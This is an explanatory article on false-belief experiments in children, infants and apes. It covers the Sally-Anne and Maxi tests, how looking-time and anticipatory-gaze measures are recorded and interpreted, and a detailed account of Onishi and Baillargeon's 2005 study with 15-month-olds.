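# False-Belief Experiments in Infants and Non-Human Primates, and the Gaze Measures Behind Them

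## What a false-belief test is, and why researchers turned to gaze

A false-belief test checks whether a subject expects another agent to act on a belief that the subject knows is wrong. The subject may be a child, an ape, a monkey or, more recently, a computer program. Psychologists use these tests to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to others and so predict what they will do. For about twenty years, the usual test was a short story followed by a question, which ruled out subjects who couldn't follow the story or answer. Since 2005, many laboratories have instead measured where infants and animals look, and for how long, while an agent acts on a mistaken belief. Some of these experiments gave striking results, but other laboratories have failed to reproduce several of them, and researchers disagree about what the rest show.

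### The chimpanzee paper and its critics

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee has one. They called it a theory because people cannot observe mental states directly and can use the ones they infer to make predictions. Their subject, Sarah, was fourteen years old and had spent most of her life in laboratory training. They showed her short videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas that were too high, outside his cage or beyond a heavy box. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so that he could not cue her. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She also did well on odder problems, such as one with an actor shivering beside a broken heater, for which she picked a burning paper wick over an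 unlit one and a burnt-out one.

Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices as showing that she took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They acknowledged that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would do herself in the actor's place. To test the second possibility, they filmed two actors, her favourite trainer and a man she showed no affection for, and offered her photographs of good outcomes and mishaps. She chose a good outcome for the trainer eight times out of eight and for the other man only two times out of eight, so her choices depended on who was in trouble. This is evidence about her likes and dislikes more than about belief. To find out whether she credited different people with different knowledge, they filmed a small child and an adult at the same six tasks. She picked the correct solution equally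 often for both. They conceded that this result was inconclusive, since a child of four and a half can do all six tasks.

The journal printed replies from other scholars with the paper, and some of these scholars, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a deeper problem. Bloom and German (2000) restate it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in the basket and sees B searching for food. A may expect B to go to the basket because B believes the chocolate is there, or just because the chocolate is there, without thinking about B's mind at all. As long as B's belief is true, both ways of reasoning lead to the same prediction, so no number of correct predictions can show which one A is using. If B's belief is false, they lead to different predictions, and A's expectation shows whether A was relying on B's belief or on where the chocolate really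 is.

In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) suggested arranging this for an animal by changing something while the actor is not looking. Sarah could see someone turn the key behind the actor's back, or sneak the box away from behind a screen. Bennett, also a philosopher, added a condition that has come up in the field ever since. An animal could in principle reach the same prediction by reasoning about behaviour alone, so he held that crediting it with beliefs about beliefs is justified only if the purely behavioural inference would have to be dauntingly complex and the mental one fairly simple. He also complained that nobody knew what Sarah took her task to be. She might have been predicting what the actor would do, or choosing what she would like to see. Bennett preferred situations in which the animal pursues its own goals and its best move depends on what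 the other agent is about to do.

Dennett had a related worry about spoken answers. His commentary described a Punch and Judy show at which small children squeal with delight as Punch gets ready to throw a box off a cliff, because they know Judy has climbed out and Punch thinks she is still inside. Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, the notes to a podcast interview with him, traces the example to a puppet show he watched in 1964. According to these notes, he concluded that tracking false beliefs could serve as a test, and that the test should rely on spontaneous behaviour such as laughter because answers to spoken questions would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists took up the first idea within five years of his commentary, but the second only later.

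### Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief test for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it. Maxi comes back, and the child being tested has to point to where Maxi will look for the chocolate. Wimmer and Perner used two such stories and counted children as successful only if they were right in both. None of the three- to four-year-olds succeeded, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page. Forgetting does not explain most of the mistakes, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could usually remember where the object had started.

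The stories continued with a check on the children's first answer. The character now wants either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead a rival. Because he is mistaken about where it is, he will send the friend to the empty place and accidentally send the rival to the right one. Children who had understood his mistake predicted this correctly 85% of the time, which suggests that their first answer was more than a lucky guess.

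The best-known version uses two dolls. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified the story so that autistic children could take part. The experimenter first checks that the child knows which doll is Sally and which is Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the belief question: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Two control questions ask where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who gets either wrong has not followed the story, so a wrong answer about Sally would mean little. On a second run, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket, which reveals whether the child simply favours one side.

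Every child in the study answered the control questions correctly. Twenty-three of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, passed the belief question on both runs, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did, and the other 16 pointed each time to where the marble really was.

In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 such studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary across studies. They found that children go from below chance to above it at around age four. The below-chance scores are informative because a child who was merely guessing would be right about half the time. *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* (2014) explains that a child who doesn't consider belief can still reason that Sally wants her marble, the marble is in the box, and so Sally will go to the box. The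 same reasoning gives the right answer when Sally has watched the marble move. Three-year-olds pass control stories of this kind, which Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe, but fail the false-belief version. Based on the 1978 argument, one would expect this pattern from a subject who predicts what agents will do from reality rather than from their beliefs.

### Four things that Sally's mind can be in

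To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief can be right or wrong. An agent's epistemic state is her knowledge, ignorance, true belief or false belief about a particular fact. Small changes to the marble story produce all four states.

| Sally's epistemic state | What happens | Where Sally should look |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sally sees the marble go into the basket, and nobody touches it afterwards | In the basket, where it is |
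| Ignorance | Anne hides the marble while Sally is out, and Sally has no clue where | Nowhere in particular |
| True belief | Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves; Anne takes it out and puts it back | In the basket, where it is |
| False belief | Sally puts the marble in the basket and leaves; Anne moves it to the box | In the basket, which is empty |

Knowledge and true belief lead Sally to search in the same place, and many papers use "true belief" for both. But in the true-belief row she is right partly by luck, because she missed two moves that together returned the object to where she last saw it.

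Ignorance and false belief are easily confused, but it is important to distinguish them. If Sally doesn't know where an object is, she has no reason to look in one place over another, whereas if she has a false belief about where it is, she should look in the particular wrong place where she expects to find it. Children seem to understand ignorance early. Bloom and German describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds needed a parent's help to reach a toy on a high shelf. The children named the toy and pointed to it more often when the parent had been away while someone put it there.

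When the standard test has only two hiding places, a child can pass it by understanding only that Sally does not know where the object is. Sally did not see the move, so the child expects her to choose wrongly, and there is only one wrong place. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues challenged the test on these grounds after researchers had treated it as the gold standard for some 35 years. In their version, Maxi's chocolate goes from a blue box to a green one, and a third, red box plays no part in the story. A child who understands what Maxi believes should answer blue. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports that young children chose blue half the time and red half the time. The team puts real understanding of false belief at six or seven. Most developmental psychologists still place it earlier, but the result is a good reason to check,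 in any false-belief experiment, whether expecting an error of some kind would produce the same behaviour as expecting one specific error.

### What a wrong answer can mean

Failing the test, like passing it, may have a simpler explanation. Bloom and German point out that to answer the question about Sally, a child must follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations and understand that the experimenter means where Sally *will* look, not where she should. The child also needs inhibition, the ability to hold back a response that comes readily, to avoid answering with the marble's real location. The psychologist Alan Leslie argued that this is hard in any false-belief task, however simple the wording, because beliefs are supposed to be true and "people go where the thing is" is normally a very good rule.

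Some of the best evidence comes from tasks that have the same structure but don't involve belief. In the "screens" task, children see a marble go into a box beside a basket, and then a screen hides the set. The experimenter puts a replica set in front of the screen and moves the replica marble from box to basket. Three-year-olds answer wrongly when asked where the marble behind the screen is. They also fail when someone photographs a scene, rearranges it and asks what the photograph shows. Older autistic children pass both tasks but fail the false-belief test, so their difficulty seems to lie with belief. Bloom and German conclude that nobody can draw that inference about ordinary three-year-olds.

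Many three-year-olds pass the false-belief test when researchers make the question more specific, the switch in location less eye-catching and the original location easier to remember. But these changes lower the age of passing by only six months to a year. Alison Gopnik, who defended the idea of a real conceptual shift at about four, saw in such results at best a fragile and fragmentary understanding. Wellman and colleagues found that performance rose with age whichever version of the task researchers used, and took this as evidence that the concept itself develops. Task demands do affect performance, but removing some of them did not show that two-year-olds understand false beliefs.

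Failure on the spoken test is hard to interpret because it may have any of several causes, but success by a very young child or an ape would, in Bloom and German's words, "be big news". To look for such a success, researchers needed a test without a spoken question.

### Watching where children look

Wendy Clements and Josef Perner took a step in that direction in 1994 by adding a pause to the acted-out story. Just before the mistaken character came back, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look, without asking the child anything, and the researchers recorded where the child looked. The experimenter then asked the child directly. From shortly before their third birthday, most children looked towards the old, empty hiding place, but many of them then gave the real location as their answer. Younger two-year-olds both looked towards the real location and gave it as their answer. The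 finding has held up well for children close to three. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy later counted seven attempted replications, all successful.

Elicited measures are answers to a direct question, and spontaneous measures are looks or actions that nobody asked for. Much of the literature calls these explicit and implicit measures, respectively. Some tests fall in between. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023), a review of work with apes and children, distinguishes "active-response" tests, in which the subject does something, from both the classic spoken test and the implicit ones.

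When researchers measure spontaneous looks, the child does not have to work out what the experimenter wants, which was Bennett's worry about Sarah. But looks are harder to interpret. An experimenter can ask a four-year-old where the marble really is and discard the data if the answer is wrong, but there is no such check on a glance, and a child may glance at a basket for many reasons. Clements and Perner's result therefore shows that a child can look at one place and name another, but not whether the look reflects an understanding of belief or something simpler, such as an expectation that people return to where they left things.

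Two gaze methods came to dominate the later work. One measures how long subjects look at an action after it has happened, and the other measures where they look just before it happens. Neither requires subjects to answer a question, so researchers could use them to test infants (here, children under 18 months), apes and monkeys. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) is the best-known example.

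Only the youngest children tested, at around seven months, are strictly pre-verbal, although people often use the term for all the children in this research. Fifteen-month-olds usually understand a fair number of words and say a few, and toddlers, from 18 months to three years, are learning to talk in sentences. Researchers use gaze tests with toddlers to avoid asking a question that the children might understand and still answer wrongly.

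## How looking time and anticipatory gaze are measured and interpreted

Looking-time research began by testing whether babies can tell two patterns apart, a simpler question than whether they understand beliefs. In 1958 Robert Fantz showed that infants in their first months look longer at some visual patterns than at others, so they must see a difference between them. In 1964 he showed that infants gradually lose interest in a repeated pattern and look longer at a new one. Psychologists have since drawn much bolder conclusions from the same simple measurement.

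### From preference to expectation

A preference test can't distinguish infants who notice a difference between two stimuli but prefer neither from infants who notice no difference. Experimenters can tell them apart using habituation, the decline in looking as a stimulus is repeated. They show one stimulus until looking drops to a set level, often half of what it was on the first few trials, and then show another. If looking increases again, the infant has noticed the change. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) gives the example of 10-month-olds who initially had no preference between causal and non-causal events but, after habituating to one kind, looked longer at the other.

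Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman adapted this procedure in 1985 to test whether infants know that hidden objects still exist. Jean Piaget had concluded that young infants don't, because before eight or nine months they fail to search for an object they have just seen hidden. But they might fail only because they cannot yet organise a search. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes the 1985 experiment, which became known as the drawbridge study. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they habituated. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone.

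The infants looked longer at the impossible event, the full swing. Novelty alone would have produced the opposite result, because they had already seen the full swing many times and the shorter one was new. When the experimenters put the box beside the screen's path, the difference disappeared, so the infants did not simply prefer the full swing. Baillargeon later found the same effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months in infants who habituated quickly.

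In the violation-of-expectation method, researchers take longer looking at a finished event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. Amanda Woodward used the method in 1998 to study how infants understand people's goals. Infants of about six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In the test trials, the hand took either a new path to the old toy or the old path to the new toy. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the new toy, even though the movement was familiar. They did not show this pattern when a rod replaced the hand. Woodward concluded that infants see a reach as directed at a particular object. Many false-belief experiments have the same structure, in which an agent first shows what she wants and the infant then watches her reach to one of two places.

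### Running a looking-time trial

The infant usually sits on a parent's lap, facing a small stage or a screen. An observer watches the infant's eyes and records when they are on the display. The trial ends when the infant has looked away for a set time, typically two seconds, or when the trial reaches a maximum length, often between 30 and 120 seconds. Looking time is the total time the infant spent looking at the display before the trial ended.

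The observer judges when the infant is looking, so an observer who knew which event was showing could easily lengthen one trial and shorten another without meaning to. Laboratories therefore place the observer where they can't see the stage, or have someone score a video that shows only the infant. A second observer often scores the same looks to check agreement. Parents may have to close their eyes so that they don't react to the display. Because attention tends to decline during the session, half the infants see the expected event first and half see the unexpected one first. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, found that most of the studies they examined kept experimenters unaware of the condition and reported how well observers agreed.

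Laboratories still differ in the settings they use to measure looking time. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed 15 violation-of-expectation studies of false belief and found no consensus on these settings. The choice matters because a rule that ends a trial once the infant has looked away for one second will end some trials that a two-second rule would let continue. She also questioned how accurately the studies measured attention, but the distribution of their statistical results showed no sign of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one yields a significant result.

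### From "looked longer" to "expected otherwise"

Suppose a group of infants looks at one event for 20 seconds on average and at another for 15. To conclude that they expected the second event, a researcher has to assume that:

1. the infants followed the scene in the way the experimenters intended;
2. nothing else about the first event, such as its colour, movement or novelty, made it more interesting to watch;
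3. the extra looking reflects surprise, and not fear, liking or puzzlement about something else;
4. the surprise comes from the particular expectation under test, and not from a simpler one that would fit the same events.

Control conditions mainly address the assumption about visual interest. The best ones keep the test events identical and change only what the infant has seen beforehand. In a 1987 experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appeared in the window. Five-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer at this event than at one with a rabbit too short to reach the window. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen. These infants then looked equally long at both events, presumably because one rabbit could have stopped behind the screen while the other came out. Both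 groups saw the same test events, so the events' visual features can't explain the difference.

The last assumption is the hardest to establish in false-belief research. A subject who only expects people to return to where they left things would look for just as long as one who understands their beliefs, and controls for novelty don't distinguish between the two.

### Paulus's case against the method, and the defence

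Paulus argues that psychologists should stop using the violation-of-expectation method. He ranks four looking-time methods by how much a researcher must assume to draw a conclusion, and finds that simple preference tests require the least and violation of expectation the most. In his view, long looking is a poor sign of surprise, because people also stare out of desire or disgust and are sometimes surprised without staring. He also considers surprise a poor sign of any particular piece of knowledge.

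He also cites a computer model by Gregor Schöner and Esther Thelen, which reproduced the drawbridge results using only rising and falling activation, with no representation of a hidden box. It also accounted for some puzzling effects of the order in which infants saw the events. The model shows that infants could produce these looking times without knowing that the box was still there, but not that they do.

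The complexity of the scenes adds to Paulus's doubts. When Jason Low and Katheryn Edwards showed adults three videos from violation-of-expectation studies of false belief, the adults judged only one of them plausible. If adults find a scene odd, it is risky to assume that a baby understands it as intended. Paulus also objects that nothing in infants' everyday behaviour suggests that they reason about beliefs, and that much older children sometimes fail when researchers test the same supposed abilities through searching or speech. Defenders reply that those tests are too demanding, but Paulus asks what could count against the claim if they can dismiss every failure this way.

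Margoni and colleagues accept part of this, agreeing that longer looking can't support a conclusion about what infants expect until researchers have examined the plausible lower-level explanations. But they reject the idea that the method is just a habituation test from which researchers draw bigger conclusions. In a habituation test, repetition creates the preference by making one stimulus familiar while the other stays new. The early trials in a violation-of-expectation test only introduce the scene, and researchers can sometimes leave them out. In one experiment without any earlier trials, four-and-a-half-month-olds saw a hand let go of a box, which then stayed where it was, either on a platform or in mid-air. They looked longer at the floating box, but the difference disappeared if the hand kept hold of the box. Margoni and colleagues add that researchers now record other behaviour and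 brain responses as well as looking time.

These controls are a good answer to the objection that infants merely prefer whatever looks new. Paulus also objects that surprise doesn't show that an infant has a specific piece of knowledge. The controls don't resolve this objection, which is the more serious one for claims about beliefs.

Kunin and colleagues tested the novelty explanation more broadly by pooling 76 studies of how 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months respond to events involving objects and agents. They calculated two effects from the same data. The surprise effect was how much longer infants looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The novelty effect was how much longer they looked at the expected event, which was at least visually new, than at the last trial before the test. The surprise effect was 0.290 standard deviations and the novelty effect was 0.239. Infants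 looked about a quarter longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, or roughly two extra seconds.

Different conditions affected the surprise and novelty effects, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to novelty. Younger infants showed a larger surprise effect but not a larger novelty effect, while full habituation increased the novelty effect and did not change the surprise effect. The habituation result is partly due to how the novelty effect is calculated, because a habituation phase stops once looking has dropped, and the novelty measure subtracts looking on that last trial. The age result is harder to explain this way, and it held when the researchers measured looking in proportions rather than seconds.

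The size of the surprise effect is less certain. Kunin and colleagues found mixed signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and their corrected estimates were 0.166 and 0.228. Pooled estimates like these have misled infant researchers before. An earlier meta-analysis of 91 studies put infants' ability to learn abstract patterns, such as the one shared by "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe", at about 0.25. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) then tested this in 30 laboratories. It compared the looking times of 650 infants for syllable strings that followed or broke a pattern, and found strong evidence of no effect. Nobody has yet tested a violation-of-expectation result about false belief on that scale. Kunin's data also cover infants only up to 12 months, whereas the best-known false-belief study tested 15-month-olds, and the surprise effect in those data was already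 shrinking with age.

### When infants prefer the familiar

Longer looking is also hard to interpret because infants sometimes look longer at what they already know. According to an influential model by Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames, infants keep looking at a stimulus until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to something new. Older infants switch sooner, as do infants who have had longer exposure or are shown simpler material.

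This matters even for the drawbridge study, where the impossible event was also the familiar one. Infants who had not yet taken in the swinging screen might have looked longer at the full swing simply because it was familiar. The control with the box out of the way counts against this explanation, because the full swing was just as familiar there and infants did not look longer at it. In an experiment without such a control, longer looking could be due to either the event's impossibility or its familiarity.

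Researchers have used the Hunter and Ames model for decades without testing it thoroughly, and past studies support it only in part. ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiments in many laboratories, designed its fifth project to test the model. Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues described the plan in *ManyBabies 5* before collecting data. They aimed to test at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months from about 40 laboratories. The infants would see unfamiliar computer-generated figures and geometric patterns, some simple and some complex, for varying lengths of time, and then choose between an old image and a new one. The team predicted that infants would prefer new images more strongly after longer exposure, at older ages and when the images were simpler.

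The results don't appear to be out yet. Lancaster University's part in the project runs from May 2025 to August 2026, according to its *ManyBabies 5* page. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) still described the study as under way in June 2026, in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They acknowledged that researchers can rarely tell whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that testing more babies does not resolve this.

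### Measuring where a subject looks next

Anticipatory looking is gaze directed at the place where an action is about to happen. Researchers usually record it with an eye tracker, which shines infrared light at the eyes and films the reflection on the cornea. The reflection shifts relative to the pupil as the eye turns, so software can calculate the direction of gaze. To calibrate the tracker, researchers first have the subject look at a few attractive targets in known positions, so that the software can match each eye position to a point on the screen.

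*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) describes typical settings. The infants sat 60 centimetres from a tracker that took 50 readings a second and was accurate to about half a degree, or half a centimetre on the screen. They watched an animated fish swim behind a round cover and come out towards either a duck or a ball. The researchers counted looks within three regions of the screen, called areas of interest, one around the fish's starting point and one around each toy. A look at a toy counted once the gaze had rested there for 200 milliseconds, which filters out readings taken while the eyes were passing over it.

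The researchers also had to set an anticipation window, the period in which a look counts as a prediction. The fish was out of sight for 0.92 seconds, and the window closed 0.2 seconds after it reappeared. Eyes take about 0.2 seconds to respond, so a look that landed in that time must have begun before the fish reappeared. On test trials the fish stayed hidden, and the researchers kept the window open for a further second.

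There are two common ways to score what happens in the window. The first look is the area the subject looks at first, the target or the distractor. The target is the place where the agent should go if the subject understands her, and the distractor is the other place. The differential looking score, or DLS, uses all the looking in the window:

DLS = (time on target − time on distractor) ÷ (time on target + time on distractor)

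The differential looking score runs from −1, when the subject looks only at the distractor, to +1, when the subject looks only at the target. A child who looks at the target for 1.8 seconds and the distractor for 0.6 seconds scores (1.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1.8 + 0.6) = 1.2 ÷ 2.4 = 0.5.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same child. Suppose a child looks at the distractor first, for 0.6 seconds, and then at the target for 1.8 seconds. Her DLS is 0.5, a clear preference for the target, but her first look was wrong. Another child looks at the target for 0.4 seconds and then at the distractor for 1.2 seconds, so his first look is right but his DLS is −0.5. If everyone in a study behaved like the first child, the researchers could report success on one measure and failure on the other.

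The first look is closer to an immediate prediction than the differential looking score (DLS), but it reduces a whole trial to a hit or miss that a stray glance can decide. The DLS is less sensitive to one stray glance, but it mixes the initial prediction with second thoughts, checking and boredom, especially when the window is long. It also ignores total looking time, so 0.18 seconds on the target and 0.06 on the distractor give the same score, 0.5, as 1.8 and 0.6 seconds. Researchers who choose between the measures after seeing the data have two chances of a positive result, so it is important to name the measure in advance.

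### Do infants and apes predict actions at all?

A false-belief test based on anticipation works only if the subject predicts what agents will do even when the prediction doesn't depend on their beliefs. The evidence that infants do this is weaker than one might expect. In 2006 Terje Falck-Ytter and colleagues found that 12-month-olds looked ahead to a container when a hand was carrying objects to it. But the hand always took the same route to the same place, so the infants might have been following the movement without any idea of a goal.

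In 2012, Erin Cannon and Amanda Woodward used a version of the two-toy design to test whether infants predict a reach from its goal or its location. Infants of 11 months saw a hand grasp the same toy three times, and then the toys changed places. The hand began to reach again but stopped before its target was clear. The infants looked towards the old toy in its new position, which suggests they based their prediction on the goal. In the same year, Moritz Daum and colleagues got a different result with an animated fish. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked towards the fish's previous location, two-year-olds were divided, and only three-year-olds and adults looked towards its previous goal in the new position.

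Ganglmayer and colleagues, including Daum, tried to find the cause of the discrepancy. In five experiments with 144 infants aged 12 months, they changed the fish study step by step into the hand study. They removed the cover, replaced the fish with a hand, adjusted the timing and finally filmed new videos as close as possible to the originals, which were no longer available. A second laboratory tested 104 more participants, including 11-month-olds. In every experiment, the infants looked to where the hand or fish had gone before, regardless of which toy was now there, so they were not predicting by goal.

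Great apes did better in a similar test in 2014, when Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call showed the hand videos to 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans. After the objects changed places, the apes looked ahead to the object the hand had been grasping, not to that object's old location. They made no such prediction for a mechanical claw. This is one study with a small sample, but it suggests that apes can direct their gaze based on an agent's goal.

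If infants do not anticipate actions from an agent's goal, their failure to anticipate them from the agent's belief is little evidence that they cannot track beliefs. For this reason, anticipatory-looking studies of false belief have mostly tested toddlers, and many exclude children who fail to anticipate a simple action in the opening trials. Results are uneven even among toddlers. Ganglmayer and colleagues mention one study in which 21-month-olds anticipated the goal on the first test trial but performed at chance on the second.

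### A reaction after the event or a prediction before it

Looking time measures an infant's reaction to an event that has already happened, so she need not have predicted anything. She may see the agent reach into a box and only then notice that the reach doesn't fit what came before. A long look therefore shows at most that she detected a mismatch. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to neural networks, using prediction error instead of looking time.

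An anticipatory look comes before the outcome, so the outcome cannot have caused it. It also points to a particular place, which helps researchers test whether a subject expects an agent to make one specific mistake. But anticipating is harder for the subject, who has only a second or two to work out what will happen and must be interested enough to look there. Many subjects just keep watching the agent, and those who do look ahead may be relying on habit, as the 12-month-olds did with the fish. Failing to look ahead is therefore weak evidence that a subject has no expectation, and looking time and anticipatory gaze can give different results for the same child without either method being faulty.

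### Eye tracking by webcam

Both methods normally require families to visit a laboratory, which keeps samples small and mostly local. In 2024, Adrian Steffan, Lucie Zimmer and colleagues tested recording at home with 125 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months, using WebGazer, a free program that estimates gaze from an ordinary webcam. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that the toddlers' goal-based anticipation was measurable online, although slightly less frequent than in a laboratory sample.

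The main drawback was lost data. The team excluded 42% of the toddlers tested online, compared with 10% in the laboratory. Laboratory losses can also be much higher, as in the first of their fish experiments, where Ganglmayer and colleagues excluded 10 infants and kept 24. Heavy losses reduce the sample size and may also bias the sample, since children who sit still and face the camera may differ from those who don't. Webcam readings are also less precise. If the errors assign looks at random to the target or the distractor, they pull the average DLS towards zero, so part of the drop in anticipation online may come from the equipment.

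Online looking-time studies face a further difficulty because the trial has to end when the infant looks away, so a person or program must detect this in real time. *A Global Perspective on Testing Infants Online* describes a ManyBabies project that is collecting a large set of labelled infant gaze recordings for developers to build software that does this automatically.

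## Fifteen-month-olds and the hidden toy: Onishi and Baillargeon (2005)

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon adapted the marble story into a wordless scene for babies, using Woodward's two-toy method. They concluded that 15-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. Most children don't pass the spoken test until nearly three years after that age.

### The trials

The infant faced a small stage that held a yellow box and a green box. The boxes' open sides faced each other, and a fringe over each opening kept the infant from seeing inside. In the first familiarisation trial, an actor opened doors in the back wall, picked up a toy watermelon slice that lay between the boxes, played with it for a few seconds and put it in the green box. She then kept her hand in the box until the trial ended. In the second and third trials, she opened the doors, reached into the green box as if for the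 toy, and held still again.

The infants then saw one belief-induction trial, in which something moved. Onishi and Baillargeon made four versions and named each after the actor's final belief. In each name, TB or FB stands for true or false belief, and the colour identifies the box where she thinks the toy is.

- **TB-green:** The actor watches through an opening in the back wall as the yellow box slides halfway to the green box and back. The toy stays in the green box.
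- **TB-yellow:** The actor watches the toy move from the green box to the yellow one.
- **FB-green:** The toy makes the same move, but the opening is shut, so only the infant sees it.
- **FB-yellow:** The actor watches the toy move to the yellow box and then shuts the opening. The toy goes back to the green box without her seeing it.

In the single test trial, the actor opened the doors, reached into one of the boxes and paused. Half the infants in each condition saw her reach into the green box and half into the yellow one. The researchers measured how long each infant looked at the paused scene.

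An infant could predict the actor's reach without thinking about her beliefs, for example by expecting her to reach wherever the toy is. The conditions rule out several such strategies, because each strategy fails to match the infants' expectations in at least one condition.

| Condition | Where the toy is | Where the infants expected her to reach | Simple strategy ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB-green | Green box | Green box | She reaches for whatever she was last watching |
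| TB-yellow | Yellow box | Yellow box | She reaches where she reached before |
| FB-green | Yellow box | Green box | She reaches where the toy is |
| FB-yellow | Green box | Yellow box | She reaches where the toy is, or where she reached before, or repeats her last action when she is mistaken |

The conditions do not rule out the possibility that infants used a behaviour rule that people search for an object where they last saw it. Later experiments with blindfolds and barriers tried to rule this out.

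### Fifty-six infants

The researchers tested 56 infants with an average age of 15 months and 7 days, in eight groups of seven, one for each combination of four conditions and two possible reaches. They tested another 14 infants but excluded four for inattention, four because their looking times were more than three standard deviations from the average for their condition, and six because of fussiness, interference by a parent or an observer's mistake.

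Onishi and Baillargeon predicted an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Infants should look longer at a reach into the yellow box if the actor thinks the toy is in the green one, and longer at a reach into the green box if she thinks it is in the yellow one. The F statistic compares the variation that such a pattern explains with the ordinary variation among infants who saw the same events, and it is around 1 when there is no effect. The interaction of belief and action gave F(1,48) = 31.24, where 48 is the degrees of freedom left by 56 infants in eight groups. In the false-belief conditions alone it was F(1,24) = 16.69, slightly higher than the 14.49 in the true-belief conditions. Looking times for the two reaches also differed significantly in each of the four conditions taken separately.

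These results are strong for so few infants, which is a reason for caution. Each infant contributed one look, and each condition compared two groups of seven infants. With groups that small, a difference has to exceed about one standard deviation to be significant, so the experiment could only have detected a very large effect. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, estimated from the published graph that the effect was about 1.4 standard deviations. Kunin and colleagues found an average surprise effect of 0.29 across 76 infant studies. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the designs differ, but effect estimates from small experiments that reach significance tend to be too large.

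Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds have a representational theory of mind, at least "in a rudimentary and implicit form". They meant that infants realise that people act on their beliefs and that beliefs may not match reality.

### Is the actor mistaken, or does she just not know?

Because there are only two boxes, the false-belief conditions have the same weakness as the standard Sally test. Infants might simply expect an ignorant actor to choose wrongly, and look longer when she chooses the right box.

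Scott and Baillargeon, in *Which Penguin Is This?* (2009), reject this explanation. They propose that infants use different mechanisms to reason about ignorance and false belief. When an agent is ignorant, the infant masks the facts that the agent lacks. If the masked fact is the toy's location, the infant has no reason to expect the agent to choose one box over the other and should look equally long at either reach. When an agent is mistaken, the infant has to keep both the real scene and the agent's version of it in mind, which they call decoupling. Only decoupling lets the infant predict that the agent will go to one particular wrong box.

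The same theory has to explain why three-year-olds fail the spoken test. Scott and Baillargeon argue that a direct question adds two tasks, selecting an answer and suppressing one's own knowledge of where the marble is. In their view, children represent Sally's belief correctly but cannot do all three at once. When Anne takes the marble away, the child has no real location to suppress, yet young children still perform only at chance. Scott and Baillargeon attribute this to the difficulty of selecting an answer.

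If they are right about ignorance, equal looking is a sign that infants consider an agent ignorant, which makes the best-known study of younger infants hard to classify. Surian, Caldi and Sperber (2007), in *Attribution of Beliefs by 13-Month-Old Infants*, showed animations of a caterpillar that repeatedly went to a piece of cheese behind one screen and not to an apple behind another. According to Heyes's *False belief in infancy* (2014), a hand then swapped the two foods while the caterpillar was either present or absent. When the caterpillar had been present, infants looked longer if it went to the apple. When it had been absent, they looked about equally long whichever food it went to.

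Surian and colleagues interpreted this as an early ability to attribute beliefs, since the infants expected only a caterpillar with access to the facts to search successfully. Scott and Baillargeon cite the study as the earliest evidence of false-belief reasoning. But a caterpillar that missed the swap should believe that the cheese is still in its old place, and an infant who attributed that belief to the caterpillar should have been surprised to see it go straight to the new place. Powell and colleagues therefore count the study as evidence that infants track only whether an agent is aware of the facts. Their classification fits the looking times better and follows from Scott and Baillargeon's own account of ignorance.

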